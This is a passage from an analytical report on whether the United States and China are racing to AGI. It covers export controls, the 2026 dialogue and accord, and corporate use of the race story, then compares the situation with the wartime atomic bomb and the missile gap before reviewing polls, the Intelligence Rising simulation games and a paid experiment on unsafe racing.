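The US government officially justified the 2022 rules on the grounds that China could use advanced chips for weapons of mass destruction, military decisions and human rights abuses, and did not cite AGI. But Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said a month earlier that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. After ChatGPT's release, according to Transformer, key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI, and policy circles in Washington took up the idea that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance.

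The export controls have become less consistent under Trump. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than those it had been allowed to export, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Selling a rival more computing power is indeed inconsistent with a race to AGI, though it makes more sense if the prize is market share. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the administration's new priority as exporting American chips, data storage and models around the world.

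### The accord and dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Afterwards the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments did not agree to limit what either of them builds.

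A few days later, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The government committed to very little. The accord and the dialogue show that by late 2026 the White House was using the word "superintelligence" in official business, which it had not done in its 2025 plan.

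The table sets out what each text commits the government to.

| Text | Does it name AGI or superintelligence? | Does it fund it? | Main goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI plan, 2017 | Once, as a research topic | No separate funding | To lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| US-China Commission report, 2024 | Yes | Asks Congress to | To reach AGI first |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Not as a goal | No | Dominance in markets and standards |
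| China's AI Plus policy, 2025 | No | No | Adoption across the economy |
| US chip controls, from 2022 | No | No | A lead over China in chips and military technology |
| US-China dialogue, 2026 | In the American name only | No | Talks about AI and its dangers |
| White House Accord, 2026 | In its name | No | Safety controls inside companies |

Only the Commission's report meets all three tests, and that report is advisory. The other texts show that both governments want to lead in AI, but neither has publicly committed to building AGI first.

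### Does China want AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion and largely agree with it. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the real race to AGI is between American companies. He still finds it plausible, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI could one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

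People who think China is racing can cite its leaders' statements about rivalry. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution. He also described it as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to a paraphrase in a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally.

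These statements are good evidence that China sees AI as a contest, but that contest need not be a race to AGI. A minister responsible for security would worry about AI even if it never got much better, because foreign agencies could use it for hacking and propaganda. Chen listed threats to Communist Party rule, infrastructure, data and the military.

When Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find security flaws automatically, the Chinese government was alarmed and pushed companies to match it. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI said it had done so. Officials did hurry their own companies in response to a rival's advance, but they were trying to match one dangerous ability that any government would want for its own defence.

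Chinese companies are much more open about wanting AGI. In January 2026, Z.AI (Zhipu) and Tsinghua University hosted a summit called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports that the speakers included leading figures from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. That July, Z.AI co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, an effort he called the Touch High Project. At least one Chinese company is therefore working towards the same goal as the American laboratories, and self-improvement is the step that would turn a small lead into a large one. Tang also promised to spend billions of dollars on safety, including research into how AI makes decisions.

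A company's aims aren't necessarily its government's, and the word AGI has become fashionable in China. *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, by Qian, describes a Shanghai bar called the AGI Bar, which jokes that it is "all about bubbles". Qian advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to first define AGI and specify whom they mean by China.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic over whether Chinese policymakers are committed to AGI, whether the best laboratories think it is near, and whether investors are funding it. The Believer's best argument is that DeepSeek's success led to high-level meetings and new investment. But the conclusion, which *Comprehensive up to date resources on the Chinese Communist* quotes, is that there were no signs of a national effort to concentrate resources on AGI. Instead, companies were adding DeepSeek's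 models to everything from the messaging service WeChat to air conditioners.

#### Several races at once

Chan answers that China is running several other races, including one for efficiency. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, which runs only part of the model on each piece of text and so needs less computing power than running the whole model. Chinese companies also compete for users, mainly by giving away their models' weights. Another race is in robotics, where China can draw on its factories and its suppliers of batteries and sensors. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

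China is also trying to make its own chips. Chan calls this effort "Manhattan Project-like", though he denies that the government's goal is AGI. In its latest five-year plan, China called for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls, with a particular focus on semiconductors. If the contest were only about computing power and AGI, Chan believes the United States would have the decisive advantage.

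Chan explains these choices partly by government priorities and partly by a shortage of chips and capital. If China emphasises adoption because its leaders prefer it, they might continue to do so even with plenty of chips, but if the shortage is the reason, they might change course as Chinese chips improve. If the government reserved most of those chips for one or two laboratories working on self-improving AI, that would suggest a race to AGI. Sharing them among factories, hospitals and universities would support Chan's view.

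### How companies took the race story to Washington

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu and two colleagues published *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how technology companies used the story of a race with China to influence American policy. Its evidence includes newspaper advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress, all of which are public, so other researchers can check what each company said and when. Liu describes the findings in the Transformer article.

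American officials and defence contractors began to worry about losing to China after it released its AI plan in 2017. That year, Altman reportedly began telling intelligence officials about a secret Chinese project. Companies soon used the fear of losing to China to support their own requests. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that America "must win the AI war".

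OpenAI and Google both cited competition with China that March, when the government asked for advice on its Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The table gives examples of what people asked for and how they could benefit.

| Who made the argument | What they asked for | How they could benefit |
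|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Fewer restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition | Lighter regulation |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI; tighter controls on chipmaking equipment | More business for the companies whose executives sat on it |
| Palantir and Scale AI, under Biden | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | Military contracts |
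| Anthropic, from 2024 | Tighter controls on chips | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Relief from state AI laws; the right to train on copyrighted works | Lower costs |

The companies all described China as the rival but asked for different policies, usually ones that suited their own businesses. Nvidia used the rivalry to argue for selling chips to China, saying that Chinese developers would otherwise learn to use Huawei's. If the companies had based their proposals only on the threat, we would expect them to agree more.

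Speakers also used China as a warning against regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, identifies a theme of "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. One speaker accepted that something had to be done but cautioned senators against adopting regulations like China's. Regulation could therefore seem wrong both because it would help China win and because it would make America more like China.

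#### What the study can't prove

The study shows that companies described AI as a race with China and that many of them got what they wanted. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI received a $249 million contract in 2022. But the government might have spent this money anyway because of the war in Ukraine and improvements in AI. To measure the effect of the race framing, researchers would need to compare companies' requests that mentioned China with similar requests that didn't.

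Appeals to the race did not always succeed. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The House passed the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Public statements also can't show whether the speakers believed them. Transformer accepts that some were sincere. Some companies have also given up money, which fits a real fear of China. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the cost was in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A company using China only as a sales pitch would have had little reason to turn away so many customers, though Anthropic may have hoped to gain favour in Washington.

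People outside the companies also spread the idea of a race. According to Transformer, much of the work behind the 2022 chip controls came from a few people who moved between research institutes and the government. One of them, Jason Matheny, had previously studied threats to human survival at Oxford. In The Cairo Review, Triolo traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling its hardware. Such people had no AI product to sell, but their institutes relied on donors. One major donor, Open Philanthropy, also gave OpenAI $30 million. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, so it supported both promoters and critics of the race story.

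AI companies stood to gain from the race framing whether or not they believed it. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that treating economic and national security as one contest with China brings American AI firms support from their own government and perhaps others. Even a company that doesn't want a race can receive this support, which gives it a reason not to correct officials who exaggerate the Chinese threat.

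### The feared German bomb

The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb had good reasons to fear a German one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written mainly by Leo Szilard, warning that such bombs might be possible. Roosevelt approved a full effort to build them in October 1941.

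In June 1942, as the American atomic bomb project was expanding, Germany decided against a comparable one. *Are you really in a race?* gives three reasons. German officials and scientists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. They needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Heisenberg also couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere.

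The Americans didn't know this. German physicists were still working on uranium in a small research programme, and Allied intelligence could not easily tell a modest project from a large, well-hidden one. In late 1943 the US Army formed a mission called Alsos to investigate. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, obtained papers in Strasbourg that showed Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

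By then the mistake had lasted for more than two years. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. The project continued for other reasons. The government was still fighting Japan and had begun to think about its position after the war, and many scientists wanted to finish what they had started. AI companies would likewise still have customers and American competitors if nobody feared China.

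*Are you really in a race?* estimates that the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. It suggests international control might have been easier to negotiate after Stalin's death in 1953. No one can test this, since the United States might have built a bomb during the Cold War anyway.

The comparison with AI fails in an important respect. The United States and Britain feared an enemy that was trying to conquer Europe and would probably have used the bomb. Even a small chance of a German bomb might have justified the project, so the decision could have been reasonable even though the belief behind it was false. The United States and China are not at war, and they have more time to find out what the other is doing. It is also easier to learn about Chinese AI than it was to learn about German physics, because Chinese companies publish many of their methods and models,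 although a secret project would still be hard to detect.

### The missile gap

In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a committee advising President Eisenhower warned that the United States was falling behind in long-range missiles. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred by 1960 or 1961. A surprise attack with that many missiles might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate.

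The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", although the Soviet Union had decided in 1958 not to build up its long-range missiles. The people who knew this had good reason to keep quiet, because the bluff made their country look stronger than it was.

Not all American leaders believed in the missile gap. From 1956, Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no sign of hundreds of missiles. But the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he couldn't reveal the flights to argue his case at home. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, made the highest estimates of the Soviet force, while the Army and Navy thought the Soviets had only a few missiles.

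Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defence, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the White House publicly disowned the remark. That September, after satellites photographed more of the Soviet Union, American intelligence sharply reduced its estimate of Soviet missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later wrote that the Soviets had four missiles at one site, while the United States had about 40.

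Ellsberg also concluded that the Soviets were probably not preparing to conquer the world, since they could have built many more missiles in those three years and hadn't. When a rival could do something and doesn't, that is evidence about its aims. The same inference is weaker for China, which can't yet make or buy enough advanced chips to compete with the largest American laboratories.

Correcting the estimate did not stop the build-up. The United States built nearly all of its eventual force of more than 1,000 long-range missiles after learning that there was no gap. The plans, contracts and military demands were already in place. This is a reason to doubt that better intelligence about China would by itself slow American AI development.

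Many of the people who spread the false belief were sincere. Ellsberg recalled that he and a colleague, both in their late twenties, declined to join RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect it. He thought his colleagues were among the cleverest people he had ever met. Their classified information made them more confident than outsiders, although much of it was wrong.

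Comparing AI with the missile gap also has limits. Satellite photographs of launch sites could settle the argument about missiles, but satellites can't show what an AI model can do. In the late 1950s the fear was that the United States was behind, whereas Trump says in the recording that opens Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* that it is leading China "by a lot". Khrushchev also exaggerated his missile programme, while Chinese officials tend to play down any race to AGI.

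But a government can also be wrong to distrust a rival's denials. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The treaty accurately described American policy, but the Soviet government assumed that the Americans would cheat. Partly for that reason, it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, as *Are you really in a race?* recounts.

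### How a feared race can become real

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, by encouraging people to neglect safety and raising the risk of conflict. A false belief in a race can also produce behaviour that seems to confirm it. Suppose American officials think there is a 30 percent chance that China is racing to AGI, so they cut off its supply of chips, and China then builds its own chip factories. If China were racing, the chance of it building them might be, say, 90 percent. If it only wanted chips for phones, cars and factories, it would still have lost its foreign supplier, and the chance might be perhaps 80 percent. The new chip factories are therefore weak evidence of a race, and officials should raise their estimate only from 30 to about 33 percent.

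Now suppose they forget that their own policy gave China a reason to build. They might think there was only a 20 percent chance that a country that wasn't racing would build. Their estimate that China is racing would then jump to about 66 percent, and they might respond with even tighter controls. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a government can mistake a reaction to its own policy for proof of a rival's plan.

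Something similar may have happened with AI from the start. In 2016 and 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's best players of Go, a game with great prestige in China. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* that this had been a "Sputnik moment" for the country. China's 2017 plan followed and in turn alarmed American officials.

Chips are the clearest example of each side responding to the other. China's plans to lead the semiconductor industry by 2030 were published in 2014, before the American controls, but Chan says two sets of American measures made this goal urgent. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese company TSMC from making Huawei's chips and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The Biden administration then restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022 and 2023. Nvidia had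 at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41 percent.

Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term. Supporters of the controls can accept this and still think the delay is worth it, especially if they expect AGI within a few years. Someone who expects AGI in 20 years should worry more that China will have a complete chip industry of its own by then. With that industry, China would have less to lose by ignoring American demands.

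So far, these responses have intensified a race for chips more than a race for AGI, but a country with plenty of its own chips could start racing to AGI much faster than one without them. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese countermeasures as a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China might look for leverage elsewhere, including in the Taiwan Strait.

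New model releases can have the same effect. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and Americans used it to argue for less regulation. After the American release of Mythos, China pushed to match it. Each model could make officials in the other country feel that they were falling behind, even if neither company intended a race between governments.

Telling a rival that it is behind can be risky too. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced that the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. The announcement ended the public debate over the missile gap but exposed Khrushchev's bluff. The next year he put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the long-range ones he lacked.

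Even a proposal to slow down can look like a move in a race. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, he also wanted the United States to keep its chip controls and take other steps to slow China, because he thought a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. According to Mint, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" intended to hold back a rival. Under Amodei's plan, China would fall further behind if it slowed down too, and if it didn't, it would be doing what he feared. A government trying to avoid a race would have to offer China some benefit from slowing down, such as access to more chips in return for inspections of how it used them.

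## Surveys, experiments and simulation games

Companies and officials have told Americans for years that their country is racing China to lead in AI. Pollsters have asked whether people accept this and what they want done about it. Researchers have also run simulated races in which participants play governments and companies or are paid to compete.

### Messages about an arms race

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, tested whether arguments about an AI arms race change people's minds. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults for the study and kept 2,000 who matched the population in gender, age, race and education.

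GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes what they read. Everyone learned that leading analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three short news articles:

- The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
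- The second warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then judged two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

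On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so one barely predicted the other. Only the Musk article clearly changed people's views, reducing agreement with military investment "by 27%", in GovAI's words.

Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had just read that an arms race was starting. The experiment therefore compares the effects of different arguments and can't show how believing in a race affects people. That may be why the article about staying ahead added so little. The warning about war can't fully explain the Musk result, because the Hawking article contained it too. The choice of speaker may have mattered, or the result may be partly chance, since testing three articles on two policies gives six opportunities to find an effect.

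### What Americans said in 2025 and 2026

More recent polling also finds support for two goals that seem to conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans wanted AI development to slow down but also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. YouGov conducted the poll a few days after Amodei called for a slower pace.

Survey questions that ask only about leadership make the race look popular. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public cares strongly about keeping an edge over China. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of respondents called American leadership extremely or very important. Questions like these don't ask what respondents would give up for leadership or an edge over China.

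Most people prefer careful AI development to fast development when pollsters make them choose. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a poll that framed this choice around China, and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports one that framed it around companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that asked about the current pace without mentioning a rival. The table paraphrases the questions.

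| Poll | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, May 2025 (The Daily Beast) | American public | Should companies get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly despite mistakes? | 77% slower, 23% rapidly |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Should development be careful, to manage risks, or rapid, to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
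| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | American adults | How important is it that the United States leads the world in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very important |
| YouGov, September 2026 (CBS News) | 2,051 American adults | Several questions on pace and competition | Most want to slow down; very few want to stop |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 (Los Angeles Times) | American adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

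The Fox question offered competition with China as the only reason for speed, so someone who wanted faster medical research had no suitable answer. To measure how much the mention of China affects answers, a pollster would have to leave it out for a randomly chosen half of the sample.

The preference for care predates the AI incidents of 2026. TIME reported a similar result from a June 2024 poll of 1,040 voters by the AI Policy Institute. The institute campaigns on AI safety, so its polls need checking against others. But a Democratic and a Republican firm ran the Fox poll together and also found a large majority for caution.

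Three times as many Americans think China is more advanced in AI as think the United States is, according to Pew Research Center, and many aren't sure. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports a Gallup survey in which only 15 percent were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years. Many of those who want a slower pace therefore probably don't believe the United States has a large enough lead to slow down and stay ahead. They may hope that both countries will slow down, or they may not have weighed slowing down against staying ahead.

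Competition with China ranks fairly low when people rate it alongside other goals. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did, but about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

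These answers weaken any claim that voters demand a race. They do little to explain why companies or governments behave as they do, because most voters have no direct say in how fast a laboratory works.

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. This suggests more optimism than in the American polls, but students at China's two leading universities are not typical of its population. Optimism about AI also does not imply wanting one's country to be first, since someone who expects AI to cure diseases may not care which country builds it.

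### AI researchers

AI researchers have more influence over the pace of AI development than voters do, because they can refuse work or change employers. Dafoe and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and found high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, most thought research into reducing AI's risks deserved a higher priority.

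Both surveys record general attitudes in a field that includes many academics. They don't show whether competition has led anyone at a frontier laboratory to cut corners. Industry employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, but because they chose to sign, the letter can't show what share of their colleagues agree. A better survey would be anonymous and ask a random sample of each laboratory's staff about specific events, such as whether their team had ever shortened a safety test because a competitor was about to release a model.

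### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the years leading up to AGI. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two actions in its own words, such as proposing a treaty or blockading Taiwan, and decides which technologies on a fixed chart to research. It can keep its actions or its research secret.

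Each team commits to its choices before learning what the others have done. A facilitator then decides the results, often by rolling dice, taking into account each team's budget, influence, military strength and ability to launch cyberattacks. "Radically transformative AI", the game's counterpart to AGI, is at the top of the chart. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

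*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The customers included AI companies, think tanks, universities and insurers.

#### What players did

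When all research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They often told governments that safety was important but neglected it in their own research until near the end of the game. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy its most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players were already worried about AI before the game.

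The 2013 race model predicts roughly this for rivals who have high enmity and know a lot about one another's progress. But a player who causes a disaster loses only a game, and a team that waits at the end may never find out what its AI would have done. Both conditions make recklessness more tempting than it would be in a real laboratory.

Unlike the 2013 model, the games could have more than one winner. Several teams often finished on the same turn, and each rolled separately for safety. If any of the systems was unsafe, the game ended badly. If three teams finish together and each system has a 70 percent chance of being safe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 66 percent. In the 2013 model, where only the first system matters, the risk would be 30 percent.

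In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In a 2025 proposal, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of such attacks would keep countries from racing. The players raced despite that threat, and the attacks came when the leader had nearly finished. However, these games predated the proposal, so the players had no settled doctrine of deterrence that would have led them to expect attacks.

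Theft was even more common. Teams stole model weights or research secrets in almost all the games, and this sometimes overturned a lead that had taken the whole game to build. In around a third of the more recent games, competition for chips led China to invade Taiwan.

Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate. Sometimes the rivals agreed to pause before AGI to check whether their systems were safe. In the few games with a treaty to slow down or build the AI jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply. Usually at least one defected, as Aschenbrenner would have expected. Defecting was harder when the players had put more work into verification, which fits his critics' view that inspections could make a treaty last.

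#### What the designers put in

Some of these patterns follow from the rules. The designers wanted players to experience a race, so a game can't show that a race would start by itself. They also arranged for companies to keep creating problems unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that governments in the game usually fell behind. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to keep the world politically familiar until the end.

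The record of the games is also limited. The paper draws on the experience of three facilitators, who had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They completed a written report for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems and rarely give exact counts, so "quite a few games" could mean 8 or 20.

Players tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. Most players came from Europe and North America, so their portrayals are better evidence of Western ideas about China than of the Chinese government's views. The facilitators became more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries.

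The simulation games are more useful for identifying what could happen than for estimating how likely it is. For example, a government that had planned only for rival laboratories might learn from a game that it also needs a plan for stolen model weights.

The designers added a chart of government policies to the game in 2023, and the paper excludes the games that used it. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which American and Chinese laboratories race to superintelligence. Those exercises were not a controlled test of how people behave.

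### Paying people to race

Economists have long studied risk-taking in contests. People often take bigger risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner gets most of the reward. But very few experiments have let people give up safety for speed over several rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) say in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that direct evidence is still limited.

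In one experiment, researchers recruited people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company in a "technological race" against one other person. In every round, both chose at the same time whether to develop their technology safely, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafely, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

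The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had worked unsafely might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe work, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

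#### Predictions and results

These three levels are a good test of the 2019 model by Han, Pereira and colleagues, which predicts that at these speeds safety will spread only above a risk of about 78 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han also calculated the equilibria of the experiment itself, assuming that players use one of four simple strategies. They reached the same prediction, that everyone should be unsafe at the two lower levels and safe at the highest. The table compares this prediction with what people chose from the second round onwards.

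| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 100% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 0% | 56.4% |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no difference. People who took bigger gambles in a separate task also did not choose unsafe work more often.

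The prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always work safely tie and earn 59 points each. If one works unsafely once and the other doesn't respond, the first wins outright and earns 110.4 points. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, one unsafe round out of nine creates only a 10 percent risk of losing those points, so the expected payoff is about 99, well above the 59 from a tie.

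But players were more likely to choose unsafe work if their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in a model that also accounted for the player's own last choice and position in the race. This is the strongest result, and it resembles the repeated-play models, in which each side's restraint depends on the other's. It also supports the warning that a race can be self-reinforcing. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that it doesn't prove that one unsafe choice caused the next, because they did not control what opponents chose.

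The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. After a round in which both players had worked safely, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe work. But this result was barely statistically significant in one of the two most detailed analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just worked unsafely, the estimates were in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, so confirming it would require a new experiment.

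The higher figure for the 10 percent group is also uncertain. The researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. After they controlled for nationality and other individual differences, the groups no longer differed significantly.

#### What the experiment leaves out

A setback in this experiment hurts only the winner, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model harms every team. People may be more careful when they could ruin others, or less careful if they think a reckless rival will ruin them anyway.

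Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from racing. Unsafe work paid an extra 1.4 points (only about 3 pence) in each round whatever the opponent did, which gave people some reason to choose it even without a race. If another group had faced the same choices but split the 100 points equally no matter who finished first, the difference between the two groups would have measured the effect of the race.
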